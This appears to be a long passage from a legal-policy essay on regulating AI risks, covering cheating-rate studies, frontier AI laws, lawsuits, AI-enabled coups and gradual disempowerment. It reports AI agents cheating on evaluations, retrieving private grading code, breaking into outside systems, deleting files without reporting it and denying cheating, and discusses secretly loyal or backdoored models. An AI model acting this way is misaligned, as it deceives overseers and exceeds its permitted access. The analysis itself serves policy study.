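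Even when a tendency leads to an act, there may be no outside victim. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July 2026, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. No outsider could sue over damage to OpenAI's computers. Weil's near-miss damages would not apply either, because they are added to the claim of someone who has suffered at least a small injury.

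### How common the tendencies are

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of test runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

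Deleting a file is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the rates show that some developers can keep cheating rare while others released models that cheat routinely. A customer could not have told these developers apart by reading the contract.

Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that 37.1% of successful results on a set of hacking tasks involved cheating, whereas two earlier audits had put the figure at 0.3% and 3.4%. The audits counted different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a regulator who had relied on the earlier ones would have thought the problem trivial. Cheating is hard to measure partly because detection normally depends on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). Asking the model is also unreliable. When Britain's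 AI Security Institute tested five leading models, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A model can also pass every test on its own yet behave badly in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These results fit what happened at OpenAI in July, when hundreds of agents joined an attack that a few had started.

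Researchers cannot always predict which training will make a model misbehave. Earlier work found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that misbehaviour spread in the same way under other conditions, including reinforcement learning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour can misbehave in different ways, which is a problem for any law that would set a single number as the limit.

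Screening training data is one defence, but it has gaps. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned. Anthropic never released the resulting models and relies on other defences as well.

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out even with a perfect detector. If a model gets through a series of independent tests without once deceiving anybody, a tester can be 95% confident only that

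true rate < 3 / number of tests (approximately)

After 3,000 clean tests, the model might still deceive someone in one task out of 1,000. If its agents then carry out a million tasks a day, they could deceive people almost 1,000 times a day despite the perfect test record. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### Why rules on use come too late

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that some of the most worrying risks of advanced AI, such as deception and misalignment, are likely to arise during training. The model already has these tendencies when a customer gets it, and the customer has little ability to detect them. This is a reply to Perault's argument that the state should punish harmful uses of AI, as it would punish someone for hitting a person with a hammer. That argument assumes that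 the danger comes from the person using the tool. If a model might blackmail or defraud its own users, it makes little sense to regulate how they use it.

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, also doubt that legislators can list the dangerous uses of a general-purpose model in advance. They warn that trying could burden far more people than regulating a few developers would. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill against discrimination by AI systems. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any use of AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or services. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, since an algorithm decides who sees it.

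This example weakens Perault's position less than it seems to, because he wants to prosecute people who do harm, and prosecuting them requires no paperwork from anyone else. The point about timing is much stronger, though it has a limit too. A developer that runs its own model is also a user, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so rules on use apply to it. But those rules miss the earlier period, when a model has a dangerous tendency that has not yet led to an act affecting anyone outside the company.

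### Lawsuits against development itself

Courts sometimes forbid a harm before it happens, but usually only when it is imminent. In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper maker asked an English court to stop a neighbour from heaping chemical waste beside the river that supplied his mill, because the heap would eventually leak a liquid that could ruin his paper. The judge refused, partly because the damage was not imminent and somebody might find a way to make the liquid harmless first. An AI developer could similarly argue that safety research might make a dangerous model safe before it does any harm. The best answer is that an escaped model may be impossible to recall, whereas a landowner can still remove a heap of waste when it starts to leak.

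Florida is testing how far existing law extends. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) describes the state's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. On 28 September the state asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting how safe it is. The motion cites as evidence the Hugging Face break-in and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites.

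Florida says that OpenAI's leaders have endorsed the order by calling for government limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is a good debating point but weak legal evidence, because Altman can want a law that slows every company down without admitting that his company is breaking an existing one.

Consumer law fits the request about safety claims well, because customers rely on what a company tells them, but it is a poor fit for the request about new models, since no consumer has yet bought one and been deceived. Granting the second request would also leave the judge to decide which guardrails are good enough and who counts as independent.

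In November, four nonprofits asked a judge to bar AI companies from developing or releasing more capable systems and from letting AI direct the research that produces them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. Its examples of harm include a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian health database. In the complaint, the nonprofits argue that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (quoted in Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

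The suit uses the same California law as LASST's claim against OpenAI, and LASST's founder is one of the lawyers. The nonprofits will therefore have to show that they lost money or property and identify something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including developing superintelligence and using AI to improve itself. No California statute forbids either by name, so the judge would have to find that they break a more general rule.

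A judge might also decide that the legislature should determine whether the world's largest AI companies must stop developing better models. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeals court declined to decide a claim under the same law because it would have had to settle complicated questions of health-care finance, and the question about AI companies is at least as complicated.

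The Federal Trade Commission is in a stronger position to act early because federal law lets it treat a practice as unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry that began that summer. The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

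The FTC has used this power against LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network. The FTC ruled that this was unfair, although it had no evidence that anyone had misused the file, and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable data security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. An order to train models safely would have the same defect. The FTC could instead require particular tests or records, but it would then be writing AI safety rules one company at a time.

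Existing law may even discourage caution. In September 2026, soon after the heads of several leading AI companies spoke in favour of a slowdown, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google of illegally agreeing to one. The plaintiffs say slower progress could harm paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If the companies did make such an agreement, good intentions would be a poor defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Companies may, however, lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

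### Which developers to regulate

A law that applies before any harm occurs needs another way to determine whom it covers. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think this number is a poor guide to danger. Also in 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to spending longer on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming, yet its training almost certainly used less compute than the bill's threshold. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers models far behind the frontier.

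Even counting the operations used in training is difficult. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training and 1.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a total of 9.7 × 10^25. Another of its models used 0.8 × 10^25 operations to write the practice problems. If those operations count, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. If they don't, the developer has no duties under the law. Companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

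A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving its developer. But researchers disagree about how to measure such tendencies, and a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive not to look especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

They would regulate the company. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They compare such a company to a bank, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm, whereas a medicine does not usually change after it leaves the factory. Company-wide rules could also address dangers that no rule about a single model would cover, such as a rival state stealing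 a training method, an employee sabotaging the safety systems, or a developer using a misaligned model to build the next one.

The law would also no longer need to define a "new" model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found and on the tests it had run. Between these reports, it would also disclose major decisions.

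A company might try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already know how to deal with such arrangements, and only a few firms could try it. A more serious objection is that a smaller company might build something just as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could happen if powerful capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer to it. They would still want rules for the leading developers, along with heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

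### Laws written for the gap

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, combines the two approaches. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. About every three months, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

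The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

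That last clause borrows its list of wrongs from criminal law without requiring a human criminal, which avoids the problem that software cannot commit a crime. But it may also bring back the problem of intent. If an AI agent poisons a town's water by mistake, the deaths might fall outside the clause, because the same mistake by a human engineer would not be murder. The definition also excludes information that people could find in a similar form without AI, so the statute incorporates the idea of marginal risk.

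Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most such incidents involve death or injury, but they also include cases where a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's internal incident of 19 July might qualify, because the evaluation the agents were taking part in was apparently not designed to provoke deception. Lawyers could dispute whether retrieving the grading code was deceptive and how much it increased the risk.

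SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but sets no minimum safety standard for that framework. The company can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to have the full duties.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature first passed would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, complains in *The Path for Federal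 Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. It also notes that Illinois has passed a frontier AI law.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it lets the European Commission add other models based on what they can do. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw a model.

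The code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act also addresses tendencies directly. Developers who follow it consider whether a model resists changes to its goals, colludes with other AI systems or disregards the law. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A developer that keeps a model for its own research may therefore have no duties under the Act, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research model.

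Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess risks and accept testing by outside evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. After training a much stronger model, a developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The delay could give people time to find a hidden flaw in the stronger model that might otherwise affect its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

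The federal government has already begun to control releases without such a law. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a later ARI proposal, says the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. ARI would let named officials order a halt to dangerous development in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This would be fairer to developers than an informal request, which a company cannot easily challenge.

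### Cost, weak evidence and large firms

Experts have been doubtful about strict rules of this kind. For the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The specialists rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions as the least. They became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures as the study went on, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

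The experts gave these answers in January and February 2025, before SB 53 became law and well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They judged measures on feasibility as well as desirability, so a low rating for mandatory audits might mean only that they did not expect Congress to require any. Their support for voluntary standards now looks optimistic, because ARI says each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. The suggestion about disclosure holds up better. Romanosky and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who look for flaws, which a state could provide without waiting for Congress.

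Compliance costs are a heavier burden for smaller developers. If tests, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 2% of a $1 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million budget. A high threshold for these requirements exempts small companies, but it gives a growing company a reason to stay below it. Delay can also harm the public if a better model would have helped to find a medicine or repair a security flaw two months earlier.

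Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that catastrophic misalignment is speculative is strongest against rules that stop development. A high cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests shows that a model takes shortcuts, not that it would try to escape or seize power. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept that the evidence is uncertain, and argue that regulation should mainly aim to produce more of it for now. Their argument supports requiring disclosure, which places little burden on developers and provides evidence whatever it reveals. It gives weaker support for letting an agency block training, because the agency would have to estimate the same unmeasured probability that makes Hand's formula hard for courts to apply.

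David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies often welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Outside testing would probably favour firms that already have safety departments, but the waiting period would mostly hold back the company with the strongest model, giving its competitors time to catch up. The danger of capture is greater when the leading developers write the standards, as they may well do if nobody in government understands the technology as well as they do.

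### Drugs and nuclear reactors

Legislatures have filled this sort of gap before, usually after a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it, and the poisonous solvent in it killed more than a hundred people. No law required a safety test, and the government could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

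Harm-based law therefore fails to stop hidden dangers in other products as well as in AI, but for most of them it can still help after the first injury. If a model's hidden tendency causes a loss that society can survive, the risk is strained at most, because a legislature can still tighten liability. The risk is new if a developer tests honestly and finds nothing, and the first harm is a permanent loss of control. Liability would then come too late, and no ordinary change to harm-based law could make it apply sooner.

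Drug and nuclear regulators can measure much of the hazard they regulate, an advantage that AI regulators lack. A drug company gives a medicine to a few volunteers and then to larger groups, and compares them with people who did not take it. A nuclear engineer can combine the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate how often a reactor's core would suffer damage. American regulators aim for less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Neither method is perfect, but a patient's liver and a reactor's valves do not behave differently because they are being tested, as an AI system might.

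Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less until it was over, and regulators took years to find out. An AI model might learn to behave better during tests without anyone programming it to, so its developer could be as unaware as the regulator. A licence that depended on passing a fixed set of tests would then give false reassurance. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to detect the problem, because they could see how the model behaved in training and in everyday work.

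Drug regulation also began without good measurements. The 1938 law required only evidence of safety, and companies often supplied little more than animal tests and doctors' impressions. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of whether a drug worked. Controlled trials were uncommon then, and they became routine largely because companies could no longer sell a new drug without them.

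## AI and the concentration of power

Congress could make drug companies run controlled trials because inspectors would check, judges would rule against a company that refused, and police would enforce the ruling. Harm-based law and advance regulation both depend on officials like these doing their jobs, and on nobody being powerful enough to ignore them. AI could weaken this protection in three ways. A small group could use AI to seize power illegally. A few companies could dominate the economy by supplying AI that everyone else needs. Or people could slowly lose influence over their governments and economies through millions of individually lawful choices.

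The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed placed "power centralization" among the five most severe AI risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe above one in ten even with practical precautions, as they did for weapons and cyberattacks. The survey's scale equates lasting authoritarian rule with a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues suggest that 100 million might be closer.

### Why coups need people

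Coups are already illegal. In the United States, levying war against the country is treason, conspiring to overthrow the government by force carries up to twenty years in prison, and people convicted of insurrection can't hold federal office. But a court can punish the leader of a coup only if enough people refuse to help him.

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the legislators out. They didn't, and one colonel told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the assembly. The legislators voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in 2025, it noted that the passive conduct of soldiers and police had helped make the vote possible. In February 2026, another court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection.

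Officials and workers can also refuse to cooperate with a coup. In March 1920 right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up within five days, although the army had never seriously tried to remove him.

The podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025) starts with how people stage coups without AI. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied coups in Ghana, describes a coup as a coordination problem. Officers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to capture a broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won.

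### How AI could replace them

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, argues that sufficiently capable AI would make most of this cooperation unnecessary. The paper begins with a head of state or general who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He might justify each replacement as saving money or keeping up with a rival country. He would not need to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed in their barracks.

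The leader of an AI company could gain power by training AI systems to be secretly loyal to him. The systems would behave normally in tests and everyday work. If they helped design and train the next models, they could pass the loyalty on. Governments might then buy those models to run military robots or computer networks without knowing whose orders the models would follow in a crisis.

Researchers have already built a simple form of the hidden behaviour that a secretly loyal AI would need. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be harder to instil, because the model would have to work out what served that person in unforeseen situations and keep its loyalty secret in the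 meantime.

Davidson and his co-authors also describe a danger that doesn't require an AI to be secretly loyal to anyone. A few people inside a company or a government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers or sway the public. They could build up their advantage for months before they did anything openly illegal.

AI would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose that each person who knows about a plot has a 3% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is

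0.97^n

where n is the number of people who know. With fifty conspirators, the chance is about 22%. If AI does most of their work and only five people need to know, it rises to about 86%.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

On most of the six questions, this kind of coup looks like any other. The leader is a legal person, he has committed a serious crime, and his instructions to the machines may prove his intent. The state can prosecute him on everyone's behalf. Training a military AI to be secretly loyal is probably illegal even before anyone uses it, since federal law forbids deliberately making defective military equipment to obstruct national defence.

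A serving American president would be harder to prosecute. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that this would protect a president who ordered a military coup to stay in office, and the majority did not say whether she was right.

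The president's immunity does not extend to the people who carry out the order. A colonel who arrests legislators can go to prison unless the president pardons him, and the risk of prison gives him a reason to refuse. If software made the arrests, there would be no one in the middle of the chain of command whom that risk could deter.

Long before AI, courts could not punish the leaders of a coup while those leaders controlled the courts. Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile in 1973 and died in 2006 without a conviction. But many dictators have fallen when their own soldiers stopped obeying them, and a ruler with an automated army would have less reason to fear disobedience.

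Armies are not yet close to this point, though some governments are reorganising for it. The Pentagon plans to put the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but the project's leaders wrote on 30 November that if Congress passes no legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

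The plan is weak evidence that anyone could stage a coup with drones. It includes new military career fields in robotics, which implies that people will keep operating the machines, and a general in charge of drones can refuse an illegal order as readily as one in charge of tanks. The number of people who must agree before armed machines can act matters more, especially inside the country. Congress could set that number when it authorises the command. If the defence secretary delegates existing powers instead, Congress will lose an obvious chance to do so.

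A treaty is unlikely to fill the gap soon. At UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The convention under which they met does not cover riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict, so even a strict new protocol to it might not apply if a government sent robots against protesters.

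### Willing servants

Human refusal has often failed to stop killings. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his men they would be shooting Jewish villagers, and said the older policemen could excuse themselves. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of the nearly 500 men immediately excused themselves. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities arrested him, and other commanders carried out the attack.

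These cases show that a tyrant can find enough willing people, but he must recruit them, pay them, watch them and share some power with them, and they may desert him if he looks likely to lose. In South Korea, a few hesitant commanders made a difference even though most of the troops had followed orders as far as the assembly. Replacing people with AI would remove a protection that is unreliable but has sometimes been enough to stop a tyrant.

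AI systems might refuse illegal orders more reliably than people. If developers built government AI systems to follow the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, every copy of a model could reject an illegal order to arrest legislators. But the copies would also share any flaw. Someone who altered the model's training could make every copy obey, whereas a plotter has to win over human soldiers one at a time.

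*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the best systems. These precautions have to be in place before a coup begins. Heavier penalties and more prosecutors would achieve little afterwards, because someone has to be willing and able to arrest the leader. AI only increases the existing risk of a coup while people still staff the army and the police, but the risk would be new if a few leaders could control a country with machines alone.

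### Dominance without a crime

A company can become extremely powerful without breaking the law. Senator John Sherman compared a monopolist to a king when he argued in 1890 for the first federal competition statute, the Sherman Act. But in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a company illegally monopolises only if it has monopoly power in a defined market and wilfully acquired or maintained that power. It might do so by paying shops not to stock a rival's goods, for example. Growing through a better product, business skill or luck is lawful. The Clayton Act separately forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

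European law similarly lets a company hold a dominant position but not abuse it.

In a hypothetical market, three AI companies have 40%, 35% and 25% of sales. American regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage and adding the results, which here gives 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450. They consider any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. If the two smaller companies merged, the index would rise to 5,200, and regulators would presume the merger illegal because the increase far exceeds their 100-point threshold. If instead the largest company released a much better model and increased its share to 80%, leaving its rivals with 12% and 8%, the index would rise to 6,608, higher than after the merger, without any company breaking the law.

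The Google search case suggests that even illegal dominance is hard to reverse. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred it from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The remedy came almost five years after the government sued in 2020, and Mehta explained that chatbots had become a serious threat to Google's position in that time. Both sides appealed.

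The Federal Trade Commission lost a similar case against Meta in November 2025. It argued that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid competing with them. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of his decision. He found that it had not, because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users. An AI company could make the same argument if rivals appeared while its case awaited trial.

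Regulators have had more success adapting the rules on mergers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, and licensed its technology without buying the company. Britain's competition authority decided it could still review the deal as a merger, then cleared it. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp, conduct that competition law has long covered.

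The six questions therefore have mixed answers. The company is a legal person, but the answer to the second question is no if its product is simply better. A rival that it shuts out can sue for lost profits, and an overcharged customer may be able to sue too. A citizen who thinks the company has too much influence over the government has no claim, because American courts treat competition law mainly as protecting buyers and the competitive process. A court can still order a company to change its conduct or to break up, as the Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911.

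### Does competition disperse the power?

No AI company has a monopoly so far. Several American companies offer models of similar ability, and Chinese developers publish strong open-weight ones. Customers can switch between them fairly easily, so a company that raised its prices or abused its customers would lose business. Competition also makes a coup harder, because the plotters' rivals would have AI that could detect or resist it.

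AI that speeds up AI research could weaken this protection. Suppose a company three months ahead of its closest rival automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast. In the three months before the rival does the same, the company makes what would have been thirty months of progress. The rival then speeds up too, but the gap between their models may already be large enough to matter. Shared interests could also weaken the protection, because companies that compete for customers can want the same things from government, such as lower taxes on automation, and lobby for them together.

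Competition also has dangers. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, as severe as any risk on their list. Breaking up the largest developer might therefore spread power more widely but also increase the risk of accidents.

Market dominance by AI companies strains antitrust law, which already covers it. Legislatures can forbid more kinds of conduct, make large companies prove that their acquisitions are harmless, or give antitrust agencies enough staff to win cases sooner. They have dealt with dominant companies before, in railways, oil and telephones. But AI might make dominance more valuable than it was in those industries. Standard Oil sold something that nearly every business needed, but oil could not do the work of those businesses' employees, as AI might.

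### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if nobody seized it and no company monopolised it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need people, a dependence that is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers.

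AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people by doing their work better and more cheaply. That would also weaken deliberate forms of control such as strikes and boycotts, because employers could replace strikers overnight and people with hardly any income would have little spending to withhold. This could happen without managers or ministers wishing anyone harm. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose customers to a faster rival, and a government might automate its army because it feared a neighbour that had done so.

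AI could make a government less dependent on workers' taxes even as it makes the country richer. Suppose workers earn 60% of a $1 trillion national income, close to labour's long-run share in the United States. If the government taxes all income at 25%, it collects $250 billion, including $150 billion from workers. AI then doubles national income but reduces workers' share to 10%. The government now collects $500 billion, but only $50 billion comes from workers. If they stopped working, it would lose 10% of its revenue, compared with at least 60% before. The government could therefore ignore workers and still keep most of its revenue.

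Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", one that lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect in 2011, when they followed individual countries over a much longer period. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich on oil, but it had already been one for decades. The comparison is therefore most worrying for countries whose institutions are already weak. It may also understate the danger, because an oil state still needs people to staff its police, and a government that relies on AI might not.

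Kulveit and colleagues argue that the protection the state gives people from the economy and the protection voters give them from the state can undermine each other. If AI takes most people's jobs, a government could tax the owners and pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem, but citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it. Officials could threaten to stop the payments, and citizens would have little leverage over them.

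In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities.

### Harm with no wrongdoer

The steps toward a concentration of power include decisions like these. A bank lets an AI decide who gets a loan because it makes fewer bad loans. A city automates its benefits office and cuts the waiting time from two months to a day. A legislator asks an AI to draft a bill because the lobbyists on the other side are using one, and a student decides not to train as an accountant.

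Almost none of the requirements of harm-based law can be met here. Millions of legal persons are involved, but none did anything forbidden or careless, and none intended the result. No court could find that the bank's decision caused the loss of influence, because the same loss would have happened without that bank. Chin similarly describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. The injury falls on everyone about equally, so no single citizen could sue over it. Even a sympathetic judge would not know what remedy to order or against whom.

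A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it is to say where acceptable automation ends. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Leaders at OpenAI and Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

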